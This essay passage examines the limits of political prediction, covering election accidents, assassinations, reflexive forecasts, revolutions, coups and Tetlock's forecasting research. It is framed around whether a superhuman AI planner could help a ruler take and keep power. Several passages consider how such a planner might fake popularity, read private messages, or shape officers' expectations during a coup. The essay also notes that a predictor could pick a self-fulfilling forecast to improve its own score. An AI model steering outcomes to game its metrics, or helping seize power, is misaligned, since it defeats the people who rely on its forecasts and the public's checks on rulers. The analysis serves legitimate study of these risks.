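The 2000 US presidential election was decided in Florida, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes out of nearly six million. To make the type larger, the elections supervisor in Palm Beach County had spread the candidates over two facing pages, with a single column of punch holes between them. Gore was listed second on the left-hand page, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan, a conservative minor-party candidate listed first on the right-hand page.

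*The Butterfly Did It* (Wand, Shotts and colleagues, 2001) estimates how many votes Palm Beach County's butterfly ballot misdirected in the 2000 presidential election by comparing election-day voters with absentee voters, who used a different ballot. Among people who voted for the Democratic Senate candidate, 1.7 in a thousand absentee voters chose Buchanan for president, compared with 10.2 in a thousand election-day voters. Across the candidate's 269,835 election-day votes, that difference amounts to about 2,300 mistaken votes for Buchanan. At least 2,000 of them were probably meant for Gore, since nine in ten of the comparable absentee voters chose him. No other Florida county showed a significant gap between the two groups.

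We can be very confident that Gore would have won the certified count with an ordinary ballot and everything else the same. The dispute over recounts hardly affects this. A newspaper's inspection of the ballots found results ranging from a Gore win by 332 votes to a Bush win by 407, depending on how one treats ballots with no clear vote, and 2,000 votes is more than any of those margins. What Gore would have done as president is much more speculative.

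The ballot was a small cause, but a foreseeable one. At 8.5 mistakes per thousand, a trial with a thousand Democratic voters would probably have turned up eight or nine mistakes. The ballot mattered only because Florida was so close, and in an election that close, any factor worth 538 votes can be said to have decided the result.

In the autumn of 1939 Georg Elser, a German carpenter working alone, spent more than thirty nights hollowing out a pillar in the Munich beer hall where Hitler spoke every November. The time bomb he hid there went off on 8 November, 13 minutes after Hitler left. Jones and Olken recount that bad weather had prevented Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he cut the evening short to catch a train. The explosion killed eight people and brought down the ceiling where he had been standing, and it would almost certainly have killed him if he had stayed.

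We can be fairly sure that the war would have gone differently if Hitler had been killed, but it is much harder to say how. Germany was already at war with Britain and France, and Hitler had named Hermann Göring as his successor two months earlier, so the Nazi state would probably have survived at first. But Hitler was pressing for an early attack on France that several of his generals thought would fail, and another leader might not have gone ahead with it, or invaded the Soviet Union a year later. The averages for other assassinations are little help with a case this unusual.

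The assassination at Sarajevo is the most disputed of these cases. On the morning of 28 June 1914, a conspirator's bomb failed to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. The archduke then changed his route to visit a wounded officer, but nobody told the driver. The car took a wrong turning and stopped close to another conspirator, the Bosnian Serb nationalist Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and within six weeks most of the great powers were at war.

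Without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, there would very probably have been no European war in August 1914. A war might still have come later, but in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009) gives Europe at least an even chance of another decade of peace. He argues that leaders in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg had each become more willing to risk war at about the same time, for largely separate reasons. If the changes in Vienna and Berlin had come even two years apart, he argues, Austria might not have been so determined to destroy Serbia, or Germany might not have encouraged Austria.

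### Many sparks, one fire

Until recently, most historians thought Europe in 1914 was so ready for war that some other incident would have started it if Princip had not shot Franz Ferdinand. On this structural view, the assassination happened by chance, but not much depended on it.

The two sides disagree, in effect, about how likely a general war was in any given year. If each year had a 20% chance of a crisis that ended in general war, the chance of war within ten years would be 89%. At 10% a year it would be 65%. Lebow's even chance of peace implies a constant risk of a little under 7% a year. Nobody can measure that yearly risk. Europe had come through several crises in the previous decade without a general war, which may mean that its leaders knew how to manage them or that they had been lucky.

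Jones and Olken remark that their finding on new wars, taken literally, suggests the First World War might have begun even if Princip had missed. But Franz Ferdinand was an heir, not a ruler, so he isn't in their data. An average over many countries also can't show what Austria-Hungary would have done without the assassination as a pretext.

The structural reply works best where opportunities recur and the underlying conditions last, so it is weaker for an election. Once Florida had certified its result, no later accident could make Gore president in January 2001, and a defender of the structural reply has to argue instead that Bush and Gore would have governed in much the same way. Even when a war is bound to come, its date can matter a great deal. If the European war had begun in 1917 instead of 1914, different governments might have been in power and different armies ready.

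Lebow answers that if the great events of the century had been inevitable, people at the time should have seen them coming, at least in outline, and they didn't. Just before 1914, books predicting war and books arguing that trade had made it irrational were both bestsellers. This is a fair point against anyone who finds the war obvious in retrospect, but surprise doesn't prove contingency, as the insolvent banks show. Perhaps the war was coming and contemporaries lacked the theories to see it. In that case the structural reply is encouraging for a planner, because a better analyst could learn to read slow-moving conditions.

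Experts' opinions on such questions also depend partly on temperament. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow asked professional observers of world politics about moments when history might have turned out otherwise. Those who believed strongly in a general law of politics and liked settled explanations were more likely to deny that an outcome they could already explain had nearly gone the other way. Lebow found a similar pattern when he and Richard Herrmann interviewed politicians and officials who had helped end the Cold War. Almost all of them thought the war had to end when and how it did, yet they also described how easily the agreements they had personally negotiated could have failed.

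Imagining alternatives in detail has the opposite effect. In Tetlock and Lebow's experiments, experts who worked through particular what-if scenarios became more inclined to think that events could have gone differently, but they also risked giving too many of those scenarios too high a probability. For example, someone might put the chance of avoiding war in 1914 at 20%, but then give each of four ways of avoiding it a 10% chance when asked about them separately. If the four ways don't overlap, those answers imply a 40% chance of avoiding war. So historians who have never considered an alternative may misjudge how close it came to happening, and so may those who have just written a book about it.

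### What accidents do to a plan

Elser planned carefully for months and his bomb worked, but the weather saved his target. The more steps a plan has, the more likely it is that an accident will ruin it. A plan with twelve steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a ruinous accident, succeeds only 54% of the time. A superhuman planner could remove some of these risks by finding the confusing ballot or watching the forecast for fog. It couldn't control how a grenade bounces, but it could have a second plan ready.

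A ruler's unchecked power can end with a chance event such as his own death. Jones and Olken put the recent risk of assassination for a national leader at under 0.3% a year, which adds up to almost 6% over twenty years, before counting illness and coups. Their results also suggest that autocracies depend on the individual leader in a way that democracies may not. As a ruler concentrates power in himself, his regime depends more on his staying alive. He can reduce that danger by grooming a strong successor, but the successor then has a reason to remove him.

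Accidents can also help a ruler. Jones and Olken compared failed and successful assassination attempts with similar years in which nobody attacked the leader, to estimate the effects of each separately. They regard this comparison as more speculative, since assassins don't choose their moments at random. After an autocrat survived an attempt, the share of later changes of leader that followed the rules was 6 or 7 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. If it is real, survivors may be using the attack to consolidate power. About three-quarters of attempts fail, so the modest effects of failure roughly offset the larger effects of success. On average, an attempt makes a country's future less certain without moving it far towards either democracy or dictatorship.

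A planner may even be able to manufacture the kind of early luck that made hits in the music experiment. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) secretly inverted the download counts shown to 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, although the very best ones eventually recovered. Faked crowds might similarly win real support for a mediocre candidate whom few voters know.

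Most political opportunities come from chance events, and the people who gain are often those who were already in a position to act. For example, a general with loyal troops near the capital could take power after a president is assassinated without having predicted when it would happen.

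## What happens when predictions and plans change what they predict?

No forecast could have changed the bad weather that sent Hitler home by train in 1939, but a forecast may change what voters, generals and governments do. Reflexivity is this effect of beliefs and forecasts on the social events they are about. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that makes itself come true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is in trouble and all withdraw their money. A forecast can also make itself wrong. Supporters who read that their party is certain to win may stay at home and let it lose, and a government warned of an attack may prevent it.

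If every forecast changes the outcome it predicts, a cleverer forecaster might be no more accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that this effect makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible.

### A published forecast can still be right

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow, because a forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast can allow for their reaction when making it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) separately showed the same thing.

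Suppose the prime minister's party would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For every point a published forecast is above 50%, the party loses half a point, because some of its supporters decide they don't need to vote.

| Published forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| 56% | 53% |
| 53% | 54.5% |
| 54.5% | 53.75% |
| 54% | 54% |

The forecast of 54% is a fixed point, meaning that publishing it produces exactly the result it states. Such a point must exist if the result changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%. At 0% the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range. The 1954 papers used a more general version of this argument, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers several linked quantities, such as the vote shares of five parties. The argument holds whether voters desert the favourite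 or flock to it. Simon's model, which *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes, allowed for both kinds of voter.

The proof fails if the reaction jumps. Suppose two opposition parties will form an alliance if a forecast gives the prime minister 52% or more, and that the alliance will lower his result by another five points. A forecast of 51% now leads to a result of 55.5%, and a forecast of 52% leads to 50%. Every forecast below 52% is too low and every other forecast is too high, so no published forecast can be correct. A smooth reaction is a reasonable assumption for millions of voters who each decide separately whether to turn out, but much less so for a few party leaders, or for a general who will either obey an order or refuse it.

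To find a correct forecast, if one exists, the forecaster has to know how the public will react to it. Researchers disagree about how strongly voters move towards the leading party or the trailing one, according to Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a study of prediction markets, explains that the effect is hard to measure because donors, journalists and campaign staff respond to polls, debates and market prices all at once. In April 2024, for example, bad inflation figures lowered the market probability of an American interest-rate cut from about 50% to 19.4% in a day, and anyone who then changed their plans may have been reacting to the figures rather than the price. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise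 well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

The prime minister's adviser can avoid some of this by keeping its forecasts secret, but the prime minister can't hide his actions for long. If he gives a loyal general command of the army, other officers will draw conclusions about his intentions, and the adviser has to predict how they will respond both to the appointment and to what they suspect.

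### Learning how people react

Computer scientists took up the problem again in the 2020s, because banks, hospitals and websites increasingly act on machine predictions about people. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which the forecaster fits a model, the model changes people's behaviour, and the forecaster has to refit it.

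Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this loop settles down. In the election example, a pollster who always publishes the last result as the next forecast sees results of 56%, 53%, 54.5% and 53.75%, and soon gets very close to 54%. The results settle because a one-point change in the forecast moves the result by only half a point. If it moved the result by two points, each correction would overshoot by more than the one before, and the pollster would never reach the fixed point even though it existed.

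Perdomo's 2025 paper drops the requirement that the reaction be smooth. The forecaster also doesn't need to know the reaction in advance, and can learn it by publishing forecasts and watching what happens. The method lets the forecaster choose forecasts partly at random. In the opposition alliance example, a pollster could publish 51.99% in two elections out of five and 52% in the other three. The party would win about 55% when the forecast was 51.99% and 50% when it was 52%. Its average result would be 52%, so the forecasts would be right on average even though each one was wrong.

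This answers Morgenstern in principle, but it helps little with the decisions that matter most to a planner. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many cases. A hospital can collect data on that many patients, but a country has few elections and even fewer attempts to abolish them, and people may react differently each time.

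Another remedy is to publish a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of climate scientists, who forecast temperatures separately for several levels of air pollution. A pollster could say that the prime minister will win 55% of the vote against a divided opposition and 50% against a united one. If forecasts affect the vote only by leading the opposition to unite, both numbers stay correct whether or not it unites. But a planner choosing between two moves needs to trust both forecasts, and the election can test only one of them.

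### Revolutions that surprise the revolutionaries

People also react to what they think others believe, and they may hide their own views. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this to explain why the French Revolution of 1789, the Russian Revolution of February 1917 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79 surprised almost everyone. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see Russia's revolution. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

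Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a political view that one doesn't hold. In his model, people weigh the discomfort of lying against the rewards and punishments for taking a side, which depend on how many others take it. They ignore their own effect on the outcome because it is tiny. A government that most people hate can therefore look secure. In two of Kuran's illustrations, everyone publicly supports the government at first, so an observer would see no difference between the countries. In one, a revolution starts only if people come to expect that more than half the country, weighted by influence, will support the opposition. In the other, an expectation of just over a fifth is enough.

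The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simpler version in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person joins in. Suppose ten clerks in a ministry are thinking of walking out, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first clerk leaves without waiting for anyone. The second needs one person to have left, so she follows. The third needs two, so he leaves too, and this continues until all ten have walked out.

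Now suppose the second clerk has a new baby and her threshold rises from 1 to 2. The first clerk walks out and nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. One clerk strikes instead of all of them, although the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A survey of how angry the clerks are might show no change, even if they all answered honestly.

This example exaggerates how fragile large protests are, because it assumes that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 people whose thresholds averaged 25 and varied at random. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the groups reached almost full participation and the others failed. They then let people occasionally act too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3%. These mistakes filled the gaps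 at which protests had stalled, and every group reached full participation within 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 did so in ten rounds, but groups of ten remained hard to predict. In other simulations, where few people wanted to act, random behaviour sometimes started a protest that would otherwise have failed.

So in a large crowd, a planner may not need to know each person's threshold, only roughly how many people have low ones. That number is still hard to estimate when people hide their opinions. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article on the fall of communism in 1989, argues that East Europeans misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed. But hidden opinions are facts about the present, so a planner who could find them out could reduce this error. An AI system that could read a country's private messages might see a revolution coming that the CIA would miss.

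The theory is also easier to apply after a revolution than before one. Kuran chose revolutions that had surprised people and set aside those that developed slowly, such as those that follow long civil wars. Many governments that people secretly dislike last for decades, and any surprising collapse can look like a case of preference falsification once it has happened. The theory also implies that the more harshly the prime minister punishes critics, the more support he will appear to have and the less he will know how much of it is real. Surveillance may reveal some of the truth, but people who know that he reads their messages will lie in those too.

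### Wars that nobody could have bargained away

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and property, two governments that could foresee its result would do better to agree on that result without fighting. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) applies this argument to prediction. Whatever both sides know about their strength and determination will already have shaped the deals they offer each other. If they fight anyway, the reason must be something that at least one side didn't know. Gartzke therefore thinks researchers can identify pairs of countries that are unlikely to fight, but can do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars.

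His example, based on Fearon's, has two countries dividing $100. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything. War costs country A $20, so fighting is worth $30 to it on average. War could cost country B anywhere from $0 to $50, and only B knows the amount. B would benefit from convincing A that its cost is low, even if it isn't, so A ignores what B says. A then makes one demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

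| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0% | $50.00 |
| $65 | 30% | $54.50 |
| $75 | 50% | $52.50 |

Gartzke originally thought that A would demand the amount an average opponent would just accept, here $75, which makes the chance of war 50%. Coletta and Gartzke (2003) corrected this in *Testing War in the Error Term*. A also has to allow for its own losses if B fights, so its best demand is $65 and the chance of war is 30%. In general, if B's highest possible cost is C, the chance is 1/2 − 10/C, which falls to zero when C is $20. This dependence on costs makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can measure governments' costs precisely enough to know how many crises the theory predicts will end in war.

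The argument is about the limits of A's knowledge, which a better-informed planner wouldn't share. If A's intelligence service discovered B's true cost, A could demand just under the sum of $50 and that cost. B would always accept, and A would receive about $75 on average instead of $54.50. A would have no correctly predicted war on its record, because the war wouldn't happen, but its foresight would be worth more than $20 out of every $100. So even if wars are almost unpredictable to outsiders, the information that would predict them can be very valuable to one of the parties.

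Gartzke's conclusion also depends on governments being able to keep their promises. Suppose B is growing stronger and will be able to dictate terms to A in ten years. B can promise not to, but A can't hold it to that promise, so A may attack now even though both sides know each other's strength. Gartzke thinks such wars are rare because they tend to be long and ruinous, and governments can foresee this. But the historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Gartzke also notes that the problem seems more common in civil wars. The prime minister faces the same problem. Once he controls the courts and the army, nothing will stop him from breaking his promises to rivals, so they may fight him early, and an observer could predict this.

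The model also assumes that governments judge their chances correctly on average. If leaders regularly overestimate their armies, a planner who knows this can predict some of the wars they will start.

### Opponents who toss coins

In Gartzke's model, B hides a fact. An opponent can also make its next move unpredictable by choosing at random, with a fixed probability for each move, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Gartzke mentions poker players whose regular betting habits give away their cards, a problem that a mixed strategy remedies.

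Suppose an auditor can inspect one of two ministries each month, and a minister's aide wants to make an illegal payment through one of them each month. The aide can hide 3 million euros in the large ministry or 1 million in the small one, but an inspection stops the payment. If the auditor alternates between the ministries, the aide will notice and move 3 million one month and 1 million the next, an average of 2 million a month.

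The auditor does better by tossing two coins each month, inspecting the small ministry if both come up heads and the large one otherwise. The aide can then try the large ministry and get 3 million euros one time in four, or try the small one and get 1 million three times in four. Either way he averages 750,000 euros. A superhuman adviser can't raise that figure, because the coin tosses have no pattern to find. The auditor can therefore limit what a much cleverer opponent gains, without a computer or any insight into the aide's character.

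Randomising works only if the auditor actually tosses the coins, since people who try to act randomly without them usually leave patterns that a machine could learn. The aide can also get round the limit by bribing whoever sees the coins land. And many political moves are hard to randomise. An army takes weeks to move, and satellites can watch it. A party leader who chose her allies by lot would soon lose them, because allies and voters want to know what she will do. Randomness protects small, repeated and secret choices much better than large public ones.

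### Making a forecast come true

In the election example, only one forecast was correct, but sometimes several would be. Suppose a new party needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament. If the leading pollster forecasts less than that, most of the party's sympathisers won't waste their votes on it, and it gets 3%. If the pollster forecasts 5% or more, those sympathisers vote for it, and it gets 7%. Forecasts of 3% and 7% would each turn out exactly right if published, so the pollster can decide whether the party enters parliament by choosing between them.

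*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor scored on accuracy could in principle pick whichever self-fulfilling answer suits it. The paper proposes a system that reports a set of values instead of one, including a version that treats all the self-fulfilling values even-handedly. Perdomo shows that checking a forecaster's calibration wouldn't expose the problem. For example, depositors might trust an analyst so completely that half of all banks fail if she gives each a 50% chance of failure, and none fail if she says 0%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a perfect 0. She can improve her score by changing what happens instead of learning more about banks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of improving accuracy steering and learning, respectively,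 and define performative power as how far a platform can steer people through its predictions.

Military coups may be the most important political case. In *Seizing power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) explains that Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to be on the side that most of the others choose, rather than as a battle won by the stronger side or a kind of election among officers won by the more popular side. Most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that it is hard to tell during a coup whether it is succeeding, and very dangerous to choose the wrong side.

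Like the new party, such a coup has two self-fulfilling forecasts. If every officer expects it to succeed, they join and it succeeds, and if they all expect it to fail, they stay loyal and it fails. Counting the troops or surveying the officers' opinions would not settle which will happen. In Singh's account of the attempted coup in the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters had little support and were losing what they had. The plotters came to doubt that their own troops would obey, called off their attack on parliament, and soon gave up.

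Orbach accepts much of this theory but doubts that expectations are as easy to shape as it implies. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data leave out every coup before 1950. In July 1944, the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but the claim stopped being believable once it was clear that Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor, whom the rebels themselves regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters couldn't make their victory look settled, because the president could still address the country and crowds came out against them. In each case, officers already shared beliefs about whom others would obey, and these beliefs limited what anyone could persuade them to expect.

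A superhuman planner might be much better than a human plotter at judging which expectations people would accept. But it would face opponents trying to create the opposite expectation, perhaps with AI systems of their own. Officers also have reason to distrust a plotter's claim to be winning, since he would make it whether or not it was true. Country A has the same reason to distrust B's claim about its costs. A neutral forecaster with a long record of accuracy would have far more influence, at least until people suspected that it had taken a side.

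A ruler who has won depends on the same kind of belief. His officers may obey mainly because each expects the others to, and their obedience can last for years without much loyalty. Kuran observes that revolutionary governments usually turn to repression and indoctrination, even against people who risked their lives for the revolution. He thinks their leaders remember how quickly support for the last government disappeared.

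## How far ahead can the best human forecasters see?

Chaos, accidents and reflexivity are reasons to expect political forecasts to fail, but it is hard to tell from them how soon. The direct way to find out is to collect forecasts, wait, and score them. Philip Tetlock, whose advice on choosing questions Barak and Edelman cite, has been doing this since the 1980s, and much of the evidence on how far ahead people can forecast politics comes from his work.

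### Experts and simple rules

Tetlock's first large study, Expert Political Judgment, ran from 1984 to 2004. He asked specialists from universities, government and think tanks to put probabilities on future events. A review of *Superforecasting*, one of his later books, reports 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. Most questions had three possible answers, and the experts gave each answer its own probability, so they answered roughly 27,000 questions, which probably explains why some accounts give a much smaller total.

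Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a 2019 article by Luke Muehlhauser, describes the design. The questions covered about 60 countries, and each expert made forecasts for four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside. A typical question was whether the largest party in a legislature would lose, keep or strengthen that position at the next election or over the next two. Others were about whether economic growth would speed up, or whether defence would take a larger share of government spending. Short-term questions covered the next one or two years, and long-term ones mostly the next three to five.

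*Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts, who typically had a doctorate and twelve years' experience, were barely more accurate than someone who gives each of three possible outcomes a one-in-three chance. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but they were no more accurate within their specialty than outside it. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened.

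Tetlock also scored simple rules that need no judgement, such as assuming that the base rate will hold or that the latest trend will continue. In his 2005 book on the study, he wrote that he found no field in which people clearly did better than these rules, and formal statistical models did better than both. So on many of these questions the typical expert had effectively no prediction horizon, because a simple rule did as well even one or two years ahead.

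The statistical models beat the experts, so the experts were some way short of the best possible forecast. This counts against the claim that skilled people are already near the limit. But this gap is easy to close, because anyone can copy a simple rule. A planner that used one would gain no lasting advantage over rivals who had read Tetlock's book.

Some experts did have modest foresight. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the book's opening chapter, Tetlock calls them foxes and the less accurate experts hedgehogs, terms he borrows from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes draw on many ideas and accept ambiguity, while hedgehogs explain everything with one big idea. Whether an expert was on the left or the right mattered much less.

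### The claim that accuracy runs out at five years

Writers often say that expert forecasts are no better than chance about five years out, a claim that comes from Tetlock. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Gardner say that the experts' accuracy approached that of a dart-throwing chimpanzee three to five years out. A magazine article that Tetlock co-wrote, quoted in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*, says that most experts do only marginally better than the chimpanzee at five years.

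Muehlhauser reexamined the scores in the 2005 book and found a smaller decline than he had expected. Tetlock reported two measures, which convert roughly as follows.

| | 1–2 years ahead | Mostly 3–5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialists** | | |
| Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | 15 points | 16 points |
| Share of the variation in outcomes predicted | 16% | 13% |
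| **Experts outside their field** | | |
| Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | 15 points | 14 points |
| Share of the variation in outcomes predicted | 14% | 13% |

Accuracy fell only slightly towards chance, and it was low to begin with. The clearest change was that specialists lost their small lead over people from other fields. The table doesn't show a distance at which forecasts become useless.

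The data also stop too early to show how accurate longer-range forecasts are. When Tetlock wrote the book, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, say that the original study did not show that forecasting beyond three or five years was futile, because it had no direct data on the question.

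### Superforecasters and questions that last months

Tetlock's second large study began as an entry in a tournament in which five teams of researchers forecast world events. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence services, ran the tournament from September 2011 to June 2015 and posed nearly 500 questions, such as whether any country would leave the eurozone within a year. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited more than twenty thousand volunteers over the four years.

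The Good Judgment Project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and by 78% in its second. It also beat its university rivals by 30 to 70%, and IARPA dropped those rivals after two years. About 2% of the volunteers did so well that Tetlock called them superforecasters. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that selecting such people improved accuracy by 25 to 40%, and that training improved it by 8 to 12%. One tutorial took about an hour to read and improved accuracy by roughly 10% for a year. If an hour's reading helps that much, most people who forecast politics are well short of what is possible a few months ahead, though the superforecasters may be much closer.

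Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from one of the project's unpublished reports, showing how accuracy changed as a question's closing date approached. It uses AUC, the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters scored roughly 0.5, while superforecasters scored well above it. Superforecasters did about as well at 375 days as at 125, and everyone scored nearly 1 just before closing. Muehlhauser thought the chart was at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly beyond a year.

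Forecasts improve near a question's deadline partly because of how people write the questions. A commenter on *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* recalled that some of the project's questions asked whether something would happen by a certain date. Suppose a shaky government has a 1% chance of falling in any given week, and the forecaster knows nothing else about it. In January, the best estimate of the chance that it will fall by the end of the year is 41%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. If the government is still standing four weeks before the deadline, the best estimate is 4%, with an expected score of 0.04. The forecaster now looks six times as accurate, although he knows no more about any given week than he did in January.

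Another commenter, who had traded in prediction markets for years, objected that such a curve depends on which questions the organisers choose. Questions about whether the sun will exist in ten years would produce a high, flat line, and questions about coin tosses would produce a low, flat one. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This excluded events everyone could foresee and remote possibilities that can ruin a long plan.

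Most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. The president, the generals and the election law usually stay the same over six months, so a forecaster can do well by learning who the players are and remembering that most things take longer than people expect. Some of the players six years from now will be people nobody has heard of yet. The tournament shows that some people have foresight for about a year, but it can't show whether the same habits would help the prime minister choose between his general and his broadcaster based on the likely effects in year five.

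### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock had also asked a few experts to look much further ahead. In 1988 he questioned 13 people, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. In 1997 he questioned 34, including 11 specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes or secession. The 1988 group estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power and test a weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for a slightly different list and also judged 40 possible border changes. They spent only about a minute on each country.

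By 2022 the last of these forecasts had come due, and Tetlock and colleagues scored them. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate column shows the score of an imaginary forecaster who knew in advance how many of the events would happen, but not which ones. This is a demanding standard, because nobody could have known the number in advance.

| | Years ahead | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
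|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Even over 25 years, the specialists' forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons had half the error of base-rate forecasts. The specialists gave the countries that did acquire them an average chance of 72% and the others 9%, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance of an event above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

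On borders, specialists and non-specialists forecast equally well. Both groups beat the base rate, but their error grew two and a half times as fast as it did on nuclear weapons the further ahead they forecast. Some of that growth occurred because borders changed in 10% of cases over five years and 23% over 25, and events closer to even odds produce larger Brier scores. Comparing the forecasters' scores with the base rate's adjusts for this. Their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five and ten years, but only about a tenth lower at 25.

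*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, reports the same pattern using AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75, which is still well above guessing and shows that some skill remained at 25 years.

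This is the best evidence against a general five-year limit, but it rests on very few events. Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2006, changed their nuclear status during the period. The statistical tests use 126 comparisons, but most countries appear in six of them, once for each horizon in each of the two years. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance of going nuclear, higher than the generalists' 46%, and it had not done so by 2022. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran, Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had all acquired the bomb, the specialists still led, but by a smaller margin.

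In 1997 the specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the generalists put it at 13%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73. Forecasters who give rare disasters low probabilities look skilful until one happens, and 25 years is too short to tell whether those probabilities were right.

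### Did slow-moving questions make it easy?

Tetlock and colleagues largely accept the objection that borders and nuclear arsenals hardly ever change, so anyone can forecast them by expecting nothing to happen. They deliberately picked slow-moving variables to give forecasters a "sporting chance", and they describe the period as placid. They think it far-fetched that anyone could name the president of the United States 25 years ahead.

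The objection doesn't explain everything. A forecaster who always expected no change would have scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons at 25 years, much worse than the specialists' 0.05. The specialists also kept their lead when the researchers counted only the hard cases, so it didn't come only from ruling out countries such as Sweden. This was true both for the three countries that went nuclear and for a longer list that added Iran, Iraq and Libya. The longer list is the fairer test, because a list of only the countries that went nuclear rewards anyone who tends to give high probabilities.

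The objection does show that the result can't be carried over to faster-moving politics. Predicting whether a general will stay loyal for five years may have little in common with predicting whether a country will build a nuclear bomb. A weapons programme takes years, and forecasters can look for signs such as reactors, imported equipment and a hostile neighbour. The prime minister's adviser could expect similar long-range skill in forecasting things that rivals must build slowly, such as a regional militia or a national party organisation, but there is no such evidence for a change of heart.

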